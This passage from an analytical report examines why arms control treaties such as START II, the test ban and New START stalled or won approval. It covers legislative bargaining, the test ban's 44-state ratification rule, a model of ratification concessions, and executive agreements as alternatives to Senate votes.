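START II set a calendar deadline for its reductions instead of counting from entry into force, which NTI describes as unusual, so each year of delay left less time to dismantle missiles. In September 1997 the two governments signed a protocol that moved the deadline from January 2003 to the end of 2007. The Senate had already approved the original text and now had to vote on the amendment as well.

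On the same day, the two governments signed agreements on the ABM Treaty. One set distinguished the nationwide defences that the treaty limited from defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not limit. Another named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Clinton planned to send all the 1997 agreements to the Senate as a package once the Duma approved START II.

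#### The postponed votes in Moscow

Yeltsin resubmitted START II with the protocol in April 1998. That month he forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by refusing to consider his other priorities. In June, fewer than 50 of the 450 deputies attended a meeting on the treaty with the defence and foreign ministers. In December the Communists delayed a debate because the Duma had no draft law on financing Russia's nuclear forces. Then the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and the Duma put the treaty off again. Its leaders scheduled a debate for 2 April 1999 but cancelled it when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

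American officials' repeated appeals for ratification probably made matters worse. Woolf and Goldman say the appeals reinforced a belief among Russian deputies that they could use the treaty as leverage over NATO's enlargement and American military action. Congress tried to put pressure on Russia by barring American cuts below START I levels until START II took effect.

Elections in December 1999 weakened the Communists, and Yeltsin resigned at the end of the month. His successor, Vladimir Putin, pressed the Duma to approve START II, and it did so on 14 April 2000. *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000) reports that the Duma voted 288 to 131 and that the upper house followed by 122 to 15. But Article 9 of the ratification law barred the government from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had approved all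 the 1997 agreements, including those on missile defence.

This condition gave a third of the US Senate a way to block two treaties. Some senators believed that the ABM Treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union and that only the succession agreement could revive it. If they defeated that agreement, START II would fail too, and they could argue that nothing limited American missile defences any longer. Senator Helms had made clear that the Senate would reject the ABM agreements, and Clinton never submitted them.

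By then several decisions depended on one another:

| Who was waiting | What they held back | What they were waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Helms, until 1999 | Hearings on the nuclear test ban | The ABM agreements and the Kyoto Protocol |
| Clinton | The 1997 agreements | Duma approval of START II |
| The Duma | The exchange of instruments for START II | Senate approval of the 1997 agreements |
| Congress | Cuts below START I levels | START II's entry into force |
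| The Clinton administration | Formal talks on START III | START II's entry into force |

President George W. Bush took no action on the 1997 agreements either. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day.

#### Whether the legislatures or missile defence ended it

Clinton had said that he would submit the package after Russia approved START II. When the Duma approved it, he still held the agreements back because he expected to lose. The obstacle by 2000 was therefore what the agreements contained, rather than the order of the steps.

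Cirincione and Wolfsthal thought no compromise was available, because the Senate would probably reject any deal that restricted missile defences and Russia would reject any deal that did not. In Putnam's terms, the two win-sets did not overlap. More than 20 senators had vowed to block even an agreement that allowed a limited system. The two presidents also disagreed, since Bush wanted extensive defences and Putin opposed them.

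The argument for blaming the legislatures rests on timing. Woolf and Goldman think the package might have passed the Senate in 1997 or 1998, when support for START II was strong. After that, intelligence estimates of missile threats from North Korea, Iran and Iraq increased support for missile defence. The Duma spent 1997 and 1998 on disputes with Yeltsin and protests against American bombing, which had little to do with the treaty's terms. Some critics of Russian policy said Moscow had waited too long to offer START II in exchange for the ABM Treaty, because by 2000 Washington no longer wanted START II enough to make the trade.

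If the Duma had approved START II in 1996, the original schedule would have required each side to come down to between 3,800 and 4,250 warheads by December 2001, seven years after START I entered into force. That deadline was six months before the United States left the ABM Treaty. Russia might then have withdrawn from START II, as Putin had warned in April 2000. Even that is uncertain, because he had also threatened to leave every other treaty limiting strategic and conventional weapons and did not do so.

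START II would therefore probably have been in force for several years if the legislatures had not held it up, though the dispute over missile defence would probably have ended it in 2002 anyway. The Moscow Treaty, which Bush and Putin signed in May 2002, made up for part of the loss. Its limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads was lower than START II's, but it did not include START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

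### The test ban's 44 required states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 180 days after every state on a list of 44 has ratified it. An article on the Peace and Health Blog (2026) calls this requirement probably the treaty's most important provision after the ban itself. The listed states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The rule was meant to bind every state able to build a bomb, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to the rule and blocked consensus on the text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

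As of late 2026, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified. The latest is Tonga, which signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a Dutch government database. Tonga is not one of the 44 listed states, so its ratification brought entry into force no closer. Twenty-six of the 44 had ratified by the time the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Ten more followed, the last of them Indonesia in 2012, but Russia later revoked its ratification, leaving 35.

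#### Russia's reversal

Russia's parliament approved the test ban in April 2000, a week after approving START II. Woolf and Goldman report that some in Moscow hoped that approving the treaty so soon after the U.S. Senate had rejected it would improve Russia's image and damage that of the United States. In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification to put itself in the same position as the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

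The revocation changed little in law, because Russia is still a signatory and must not undermine the treaty before it enters into force. The number of required ratifications still missing rose from eight to nine, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, but eight were already enough to keep the treaty out of force. The political loss was greater. In a joint declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supporters of the treaty regretted both the revocation and "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the required states that had not ratified. Russia also showed that progress towards entry into force can be undone. Even if the United States and China ratified tomorrow, other states could revoke their ratifications before India ratified.

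The 44-state rule gives each listed government a veto over the treaty's entry into force. That veto lasts only until the final ratification, because once a treaty like this is in force, one state's departure does not end it for the others. A government that wants something in return therefore has a strong incentive to demand it before ratifying. In 1998, for example, India said it would sign only if the United States presented a schedule for eliminating its nuclear weapons.

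#### The arithmetic of unanimity

Requiring every state on a long list to ratify is risky, even if each is likely to do so. If each of the 44 ratifies with a probability of 0.95, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^44, or about 0.10. For an even chance of success, each state's probability would have to be above 0.98. The last column of the table shows how much easier it would be if any 40 of the 44 were enough.

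| Chance that each state ratifies | Chance that all 44 ratify | Chance that at least 40 ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 55% |
| 95% | 10% | 93% |
| 99% | 64% | Over 99% |

These figures are not a forecast, because states differ greatly in how likely they are to ratify. A 95% chance of ratifying might have been a reasonable estimate for Norway in 1996, but it never was for North Korea. If 43 states were certain to ratify and the last had a 5% chance of doing so, the treaty would have a 5% chance of entering into force.

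States also consider what others do. Russia followed the American example when it revoked its ratification, and Pakistan has tied its position to India's. A crisis between major powers can make several governments more reluctant at once. When states tend to move together, the chance that all of them ratify can be much higher than if they decided independently. If the 44 states formed four blocs that each acted as one, and each bloc had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 81%.

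But states that watch one another can also end up waiting for each other. If two rivals would each ratify once the other had, both might ratify, or neither might, because neither has a reason to go first. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring, has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together. WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) quotes him saying this would "certainly be a powerful step forward". Ratifying together would remove the fear of going first, but an American president would still need 67 votes in a full Senate, and six other states would still need to ratify.

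If ratification by any 35 of the 44 states had been enough, the test ban would be in force today, but it would not bind the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only Britain and France would be parties. The drafters chose to make sure the treaty would include the states that mattered most, even though this made it less likely to take effect.

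### What the test ban does without entry into force

The CTBT still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force, but its international monitoring system already operates provisionally. Floyd put the number of stations at 307 in an interview with Altun and Oran (2026), *Türkiye, nükleer deneme karşıtı anlaşmanın güçlü destekçilerinden biri*. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere and test the air for radioactive material. Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), says the system works better than the treaty's negotiators expected.

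On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, which matters most for very small explosions. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting one at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Data from the monitoring system and other civilian seismic networks were inconclusive. Inspectors sent soon after the event might have settled the question, though the treaty's executive council would first have had to vote to send them. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary technical measures at their test sites until the treaty takes effect. Non-governmental experts proposed such measures as early as 2005, and some governments called them premature.

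Countries have also mostly refrained from testing. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than 12 in the three decades since, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). North Korea carried out six of those. The treaty doesn't explain all of the decline, since the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before anyone had signed it. Both had other reasons to stop then, but the treaty has probably made it more embarrassing to start again.

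These moratoria are national policies, so each government can end its own unilaterally. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Both countries deny the accusations, and nobody has independently confirmed them. Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that his country would test only if the United States did so first. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat, said in November 2026 that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

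Four days later, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

### Governments that withhold ratification on purpose

Some treaties stay unratified because governments decide not to ask their legislatures for approval. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set equal limits on tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty entered into force. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, 30 states signed an adapted version with separate limits for each country. All 30 had to ratify it before it could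 take effect.

At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to close some of its bases in Georgia. NATO governments decided not to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept these promises. Russia ratified it in 2004 and complained that NATO's condition was not in the treaty. No NATO member ever ratified it. The US Senate did not vote because no president asked it to, so nobody knows whether 67 senators would have agreed.

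The pressure had some effect. Russia handed over its bases at Akhalkalaki and Batumi in 2007, although Georgia was also pressing it to leave. But Russian troops stayed in Moldova, and in December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original 1990 treaty, citing NATO's refusal to ratify the new one among its reasons. NATO lost the inspections and data exchanges that the original treaty provided. Withholding approval is useful only while the other side still wants the treaty, as the Duma had found with START II.

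China signed the test ban on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and says it supports the treaty. The government later submitted the treaty to the National People's Congress, which has never voted on it. The Communist Party's leadership decides such matters before any vote, so the delay is almost certainly the government's choice.

China's reason for not ratifying is harder to establish. NATO stated publicly what Russia had to do, but China has made no comparable demand of the United States. Outside analysts usually infer that it is waiting for Washington to ratify. China may also want to keep the option of testing, because it has conducted about 45 tests to the United States' more than 1,000 and so has much less data for designing and maintaining warheads without new ones. An American ratification would probably bring a Chinese one if China is waiting for Washington, but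 it might not if China wants to keep the option of testing. The United States could find out only by ratifying first, and its own accusation about Lop Nur makes it harder to find the 67 Senate votes needed.

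## How other arms control treaties won approval

Presidents have often won Senate approval for arms control treaties, but rarely without making domestic concessions. The table covers four treaties that the Senate approved.

| Treaty | Signature to Senate approval | Vote | Main concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 7 weeks | 80–19 | Four safeguards for the nuclear weapons programme |
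| INF Treaty (1987) | 5½ months | 93–5 | Soviet confirmation of disputed terms and a rule on interpretation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 4 years 3 months | 74–26 | 28 conditions and a merger of government agencies |
| New START (2010) | 8½ months | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex |

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported it on condition that the government adopt four safeguards: an extensive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better detection of foreign tests. President Kennedy promised all four in a letter to the Senate's leaders two weeks before the vote.

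Senators bargained mostly over what the INF Treaty's text meant. In May 1988 they held up the floor debate because American and Soviet officials disagreed about inspections, and the two foreign ministers settled the matter in Geneva that month. After several years of disputing the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty, senators also required future presidents to interpret the INF Treaty as the president and the Senate understood it at the time of the vote.

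The Chemical Weapons Convention failed to reach a vote in September 1996 largely because Bob Dole, then the Republican candidate for president, came out against it. Clinton won over several opponents the following spring. He agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department, which Jesse Helms had long wanted, and Helms let the treaty out of his committee while still opposing it. Dole endorsed it the day before the vote, saying the new conditions met his concerns. Trent Lott, the majority leader, voted yes after receiving a letter in which Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other member countries used it to spread chemical weapons.

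### Why a dove pays more

Obama made far larger concessions to win Senate approval of New START than George W. Bush had made for the similar Moscow Treaty, which the Senate approved 95 to 0. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that senators can infer that a hawk who favours a treaty has good reasons, whereas a dove might favour even a bad one. The *ratification premium* is the extra concessions a dove makes to overcome that suspicion.

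In their model, each politician judges a level of military effort by

U = (1 − m) + γ · m / (m + f)

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and *f* is the same share for the adversary. The first term is what the country has left for other uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are disputing, which grows with its relative strength. Hawks care more about the second term, so they have a higher γ.

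A politician with a low enough γ would cut military effort even if the adversary did nothing in return. In a mathematical appendix, Kreps and colleagues show that the largest one-sided cut a politician would accept is (*m* + *f*) − γ*f*/(*m* + *f*). If *m* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.1, a dove with a γ of 1.2 would accept a one-sided cut of up to 0.1, while a politician with a γ of 2 would accept none.

The president knows whether the adversary will comply with the treaty, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. Suppose that senator puts the chance of compliance at 50%. If the president would sign only when the adversary was going to comply, the signature shows that it will, and the senator can vote yes with confidence. The senator learns nothing from the signature of a dove who would sign either way, and still puts the chance at 50%.

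A senator who specialises in defence can solve this problem. The specialist has the same information as the president and would never accept cuts that the adversary would not match, so other senators can infer from an endorsement that the treaty is safe. But defence specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. Suppose the pivotal senator would accept a cut of 10 units if the adversary complied, but the specialist would accept only 6. The president could propose 6 and be sure of approval, or propose 10 without the endorsement and risk defeat.

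Senators have to reject some unendorsed treaties, because otherwise a dovish president would send them unsafe ones too. In the model, they approve a deep, unendorsed cut with probability c/(c + G), where *c* is what the president loses if the treaty is defeated and *G* is what the president would gain from the cut even if the adversary cheated. If *G* is three times *c*, the treaty has a one in four chance of approval. Presidents who want cuts more have a larger *G*, so even their sound treaties are generally less likely to be approved.

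The president can also win the endorsement with a side payment, a benefit given to legislators in return for support. For example, the specialist might accept the cut of 10 in exchange for 4 units of new spending on weapons the treaty does not cover. A specialist from the other party will demand more, to make up for giving the president a political victory.

In the model, even a paid endorsement informs senators, because the specialist would charge much more to support a treaty the adversary was going to break. If the price is 4 for a safe treaty and 12 for an unsafe one, senators who see a payment of 4 can infer that the treaty is safe. Real senators would find this inference hard to make, because they would need to know what the specialist would have charged in both cases.

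The endorsement is not always worth the concessions needed to win it. If the specialist is very hawkish or very partisan, the president may do better to refuse and risk the vote without it. Polarisation increases the concessions required because it widens the distance between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator and makes denying the president a victory more valuable. Kreps and colleagues point out that observers cannot tell these two effects apart, since a partisan senator behaves exactly like a more hawkish one.

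### What Nixon, Carter and Obama paid

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of agreements on broadly similar subjects. In each pair, a Republican president signed one agreement and a Democrat signed the other.

Nixon concluded the SALT I agreements in 1972, and both passed the Senate 88 to 2. The Joint Chiefs asked for money for the new Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, and Nixon agreed. This was a minor concession because, as his national security adviser Henry Kissinger later said, the administration was "determined to do [this] anyway".

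Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber and used his inaugural address to call for the elimination of nuclear weapons. After the 1978 elections, his staff calculated that SALT II needed the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators. They failed to win over Henry Jackson, who had helped to pass the 1963 test ban, or Howard Baker, the Republican leader, who was preparing to run for president. They then turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. Nunn wanted military spending to grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and Carter had planned 3%. On 12 December 1979, Carter announced growth of about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and Carter gave up on the vote.

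Kreps and colleagues think Carter's concessions had nearly won approval before events abroad raised the concessions needed too far. They cite Dan Caldwell, whose study of the SALT II debate concluded that the treaty would have passed in the second half of August 1979. Woolf's doubts about the treaty's support before the invasion seem at least as well founded. The Foreign Relations Committee's vote fell short of two-thirds, and five days after Carter's announcement, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him that American military strength was still slipping. Nunn is also an imperfect example of the theory, since his voting record put him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator.

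The comparison between Bush and Obama is stronger because their treaties were more alike. Neither required the United States and Russia to destroy warheads, though Bush's had no inspections of its own. Michael McFaul, who worked on New START at the White House, told Kreps that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could.

Obama offered $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010. Republicans had effectively made Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the comprehensive test ban in 1999, their negotiator on the treaty. The administration contacted him at least thirty times. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, it raised the offer by $4.1 billion, to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer and won the endorsement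 of Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also wrote in favour of the treaty.

This outcome fits the claim that doves pay more, but it raises a problem for the explanation of why payment works. Kyl was as well informed as any senator, and in the model his refusal at that price should have worried his colleagues, but thirteen Republicans still voted yes. Some may have wanted the money itself. Tennessee's senators, Corker and Lamar Alexander, both supported the treaty, and one of the largest projects in the package was a uranium plant at Oak Ridge in their state.

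The model also leaves out people who control the agenda. Kreps and colleagues expect side payments to involve defence, because a specialist who accepted something unrelated would look as if their support had been bought. But Clinton gave Helms a government reorganisation in exchange for cooperation on the chemical weapons treaty. As committee chairman, Helms only had to stop blocking the treaty, and he never endorsed it.

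### Hawks, doves and elections

Several later studies support the idea that the public trusts hawks more when they make peace. Others find that foreign governments and publics prefer dealing with doves, because doves want cooperation for its own sake. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, tries to reconcile these findings by distinguishing leaders who face voters from those who do not.

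An elected leader has to persuade a public that knows less about foreign affairs than the leader does, so a hawkish reputation helps. An autocrat has much less need to do this, and the officials who might remove him usually know as much as he does, so a hawkish reputation gives him no special advantage with them. Goldfien therefore expects rivals to make peace most easily when a hawk leads the democracy and a dove leads the autocracy.

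Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev are his main example. In July 1986 Nixon urged Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president, and Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that Americans trusted him. Gorbachev could replace hard-line officials, including his foreign minister, without worrying about voters. His manner also helped Reagan at home. When Gorbachev came to Washington to sign the INF Treaty, twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably.

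Goldfien's other case, the peace between Egypt and Israel, follows the same pattern under very different conditions. But he chose two successes, so his cases cannot show how often a hawk and a dove fail to make peace or how often other pairings succeed. He leaves a study of all rivalries to future research. Nixon's opening to China, the best-known example of a hawk making peace, fits only half of the theory, since few would call Mao Zedong a dove. Goldfien thinks dovish leaders emerging in Moscow or Beijing could matter as much today as hawkish leadership in the West.

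His argument also concerns voters, who may pay little attention to a treaty. In a Pew survey shortly before the vote on New START, 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. The evidence on ratification better supports the mechanism in Kreps and colleagues' model, in which less informed senators take cues from better informed ones.

### Conditions the other side has to accept

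Internationally, the easiest concessions to make are those that bind only the country making them. The Senate has not amended the text of any arms control treaty since the Second World War, according to *Arms Control Ratification* (Woolf, 2015). Since the INF Treaty, it has instead attached long lists of conditions, such as requirements for reports, certifications and spending on weapons programmes. The resolution on New START had 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations. None of these changed Russia's obligations, so the president did not have to renegotiate the treaty.

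The INF Treaty was a rare exception because the Senate's resolution required Reagan to obtain Soviet agreement that the clarifications made in Geneva were as binding as the treaty. This carried little risk, since the Soviet Union had already accepted the clarifications. Senators had secured them by delaying the vote while both governments were eager to finish.

Woolf says that the Senate's conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its obligations either, but this is doubtful for at least one condition. It forbids samples that inspectors take in the United States from leaving the country for analysis, although the convention allows inspectors to send samples to approved laboratories abroad. The 1998 implementing law went further and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Critics warned that other countries could copy these exemptions, which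 would weaken inspections everywhere.

Reporting requirements can also accomplish little. When the Senate approved START, it asked for an assessment of what the United States had gained and lost militarily from arms control treaties. Hafemeister found in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the government's response focused on minor issues and omitted the assessment.

A statement attached to a treaty during ratification can provoke objections abroad even if it binds nobody there. In late October 2010 Konstantin Kosachev, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, objected to three understandings that the Senate committee had attached to New START, on missile defence, rail-mobile missiles and long-range missiles with conventional warheads. His committee then suspended its work on the treaty. Kosachev had proposed the suspension before Americans voted in November, although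 World Politics Review's *The Midterms, New START and Obama's Nonproliferation Agenda* attributed it to Republican gains in those elections.

Spring and Cohen (2010), in *Russia's Duma Decision to Delay Consideration of New START*, argued that the United States and Russia probably could not agree on what the treaty meant and that the Senate should wait. They wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that opposed the treaty. Each legislature dealt with the disagreement by recording its own interpretation. The Duma approved the treaty in January 2011 with statements responding to the Senate's, and the treaty entered into force that February.

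### Bringing senators into the talks

After three treaties in a row stalled in the 1970s, Senate leaders tried to involve senators before there was a text to vote on. In January 1985, the Senate unanimously approved the creation of the Arms Control Observer Group (Office of Senator Bob Dole, 1985, *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets*). Its twelve members, drawn from both parties, received classified briefings, joined American delegations at the talks, questioned the negotiators and met Soviet delegates informally.

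The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* says the group's influence is hard to prove because both parties favoured arms control in those years. As evidence that the group helped, the article says every original member voted for the INF Treaty. But Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, whom it lists as a founding member, was one of the five senators who voted against the treaty. Twelve senators chosen at random from the 98 who voted would have included 0.6 opponents on average, so the observers' votes look much like everyone else's.

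The observers may still have influenced other senators in ways that their own votes don't show. In September 1987, senators expected a battle over ratifying the INF Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Agreement Faces Battle for Ratification, Senators Predict*. A participant in the negotiations recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that the American team had kept a core group of knowledgeable senators involved throughout. The treaty passed easily, but it might have done so without observers, since Reagan supported it and Gorbachev was popular in the United States.

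The group's later history shows that early access can also help a treaty's opponents. In 1999 Lott turned it into the National Security Working Group, with a wider remit, and it did little for a decade. The Obama administration used it to brief senators on New START from 2009. Kyl, a leading member, used the meetings to look for weaknesses in the treaty and attack them in front of colleagues. Only four of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START belonged to the group.

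Carl Levin, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, still thought the briefings had prevented problems by letting officials answer questions early. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) suggests that Kyl could not have behaved this way in the original group, whose members took it more seriously, but concedes that this is speculation.

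The model of the ratification premium helps explain the mixed record. Briefings increase the number of senators whose judgement others trust, and each of them can then demand concessions in return for support. An administration may meet these demands during the talks, but the senators can still ask for more once the president has signed. Observers are most useful when the informed senators already lean towards a treaty, as most did in the 1980s.

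### Voting before or after an election

Obama won Senate approval of New START in December 2010, after the midterm elections but before the new senators took their seats. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that this timing gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to break with their party. It puts the margin at four votes, apparently counting from 67, which is two-thirds of the full Senate. Only 97 senators voted, so the treaty needed 65 votes and passed by a margin of six.

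The treaty would probably have failed if the vote had waited for the new Senate. Democrats and their allies held 58 seats in December and 53 from January, and three of the thirteen Republican supporters were leaving. If every Democrat and the ten remaining Republicans had voted yes, the treaty would have had 63 votes and needed four more. Waiting until after the election had already strengthened Kyl's position, because Republicans gained seats, and Obama raised his offer.

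An approaching election can help or hurt a treaty, depending on whether a candidate can gain from its defeat. In 1988 Republicans wanted the INF Treaty as proof that Reagan's military build-up had worked, and Democrats wanted it too, so neither party gained by opposing it. In 1996 Dole could distinguish himself from Clinton by opposing the chemical weapons treaty, but he had less reason to oppose it after he lost the election.

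### When the price undoes the treaty

If a president wins the specialist's approval for a cut of 10 by adding 4 units of new weapons, the country's military effort falls by only 6, which the specialist would have accepted without the new weapons. The deal still makes sense if the foreign government would not have signed for a cut of less than 8, but that government gets a smaller reduction than the treaty suggests. In the model, the foreign government does not react to the new weapons. Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered.

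The Limited Test Ban Treaty shows that concessions made to win approval can undermine one purpose of a treaty and leave another intact. The United States carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after 1963 as before, all of them underground, and continued to develop new warheads. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, partly because of the safeguards. But it also aimed to stop radioactive fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, and moving those tests underground mostly achieved this.

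To win approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Clinton gave up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the one part of the government whose main job was arms control. It closed in 1999. The concession did not involve chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023.

New START is harder to judge. The United States reduced its deployed warheads, as counted under the treaty, from 1,800 in early 2011 to 1,350 seven years later, so the new money did not increase their number. Much of the arsenal was ageing, and a president would probably have replaced it even without a treaty. Some of the promised spending was also delayed. In 2012, when senators could no longer withdraw their votes for the treaty, the administration postponed a plutonium laboratory that had been part of the bargain.

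The Senate also required Obama to certify that he intended to modernise or replace the country's nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. The treaty's limits ended in February 2026 after fifteen years, while the new missiles and submarines are meant to serve into the 2070s and 2080s.

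## Agreements made without a two-thirds Senate vote

A president who cannot find 67 votes, or does not want to make the concessions needed to win them, can instead make an executive agreement, which does not require a two-thirds Senate vote. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of the binding agreements the United States makes are executive agreements. The Constitution does not mention them, but presidents have made them since the 1790s, and the Supreme Court has accepted some as valid.

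Arms control is different, because presidents have usually sent major agreements to the Senate as treaties. But they have also used other means to limit U.S. weapons or those of another country.

| Route | Main case | Approval needed in Washington | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional-executive agreement | SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | A law passed by both houses | Yes |
| Political commitment | Iran nuclear deal (2015) | The president's, unless Congress overrode him | No |
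| Parallel unilateral steps | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991) | The president's | No |
| Provisional application | Conventional forces treaty (1992) | The president's, after the Senate had approved the treaty | Yes, until a state gives notice |

### Approval by both houses

A congressional-executive agreement gets its domestic authority from an ordinary law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains that Congress can pass this law before the negotiations, to permit a type of agreement, or afterwards, to approve a signed text. It can also combine the two approaches. For trade agreements, Congress often sets negotiating objectives first and promises a vote under "fast-track" rules if the president follows those objectives.

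President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, the same day as the ABM Treaty. It froze each side's launchers for long-range missiles at roughly existing levels for five years, while the two governments negotiated a permanent agreement. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate alone and the Interim Agreement to both houses. The House approved the Interim Agreement by 329 to 7 and the Senate by 88 to 2.

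Senators still won a concession. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States with 1,054. Henry Jackson persuaded the Senate to add a request that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. He later used that standard to argue against SALT II.

The Interim Agreement would have passed easily as a treaty, so it is a poor test of whether using a law instead helps in a divided Congress. In a Senate split 53 to 47, with the smaller party united behind an agreement, a treaty would need 20 votes from the larger party. A law would need 13, or 4 if Congress had already granted fast-track rules that prevent a filibuster. But a law would also need a majority in the House, which doesn't vote on treaties, so a president whose opponents control the House might do better with a treaty.

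When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union announced separately that they would keep to its limits. The Carter administration treated its announcement as a statement of policy that created no new legal duty and therefore needed no vote.

### A promise without legal force

A political commitment is an international promise that is not legally binding. The executive branch claims the power to make such promises without Congress. Congress has often objected, especially when the promise involves American troops. In 1969 the Senate resolved that a promise to defend another country should require action by both branches, but the resolution had no legal effect.

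The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 was a political commitment with unusually detailed terms. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it and to admit international inspectors. The United States and other governments agreed to lift sanctions. Obama could carry out the American side at first because Congress had already given the president power to waive sanctions. Only Congress could repeal the sanctions laws themselves, and the deal postponed that step for about eight years.

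Congress had prepared for the deal by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act that May, a "report-and-wait" law, which makes the president submit an agreement and wait while Congress considers it. Until a review period ended, Obama could not waive the sanctions Congress had imposed. Congress could use that time to pass a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto.

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, whereas the Iran deal's opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Thirty-four senators could therefore save the deal, and 41 could keep a resolution of disapproval from reaching a vote. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution and 42 voted against, two votes short of the 60 needed, so the resolution failed. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal, but this did not block it.

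Obama avoided a defeat in the Senate but did not reduce the opposition there. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump did so in May 2018 without needing a vote in Congress. Mulligan explains that a president who can make a non-binding commitment alone can also withdraw from it without Congress. Iran kept to the main nuclear limits for about another year, then began to exceed them.

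Obama could not have found 67 Senate votes for a treaty with Iran. Without one, the United States took part in the nuclear deal for less than three years, during which Iran shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and accepted closer inspection. That was worth having, but supporters who expected American participation to last underestimated how easily a successor could end it.

Since September 2023, the executive branch has had to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress. The requirement exempts agreements made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding between two militaries might never reach the committees that oversee diplomacy.

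### Parallel unilateral steps

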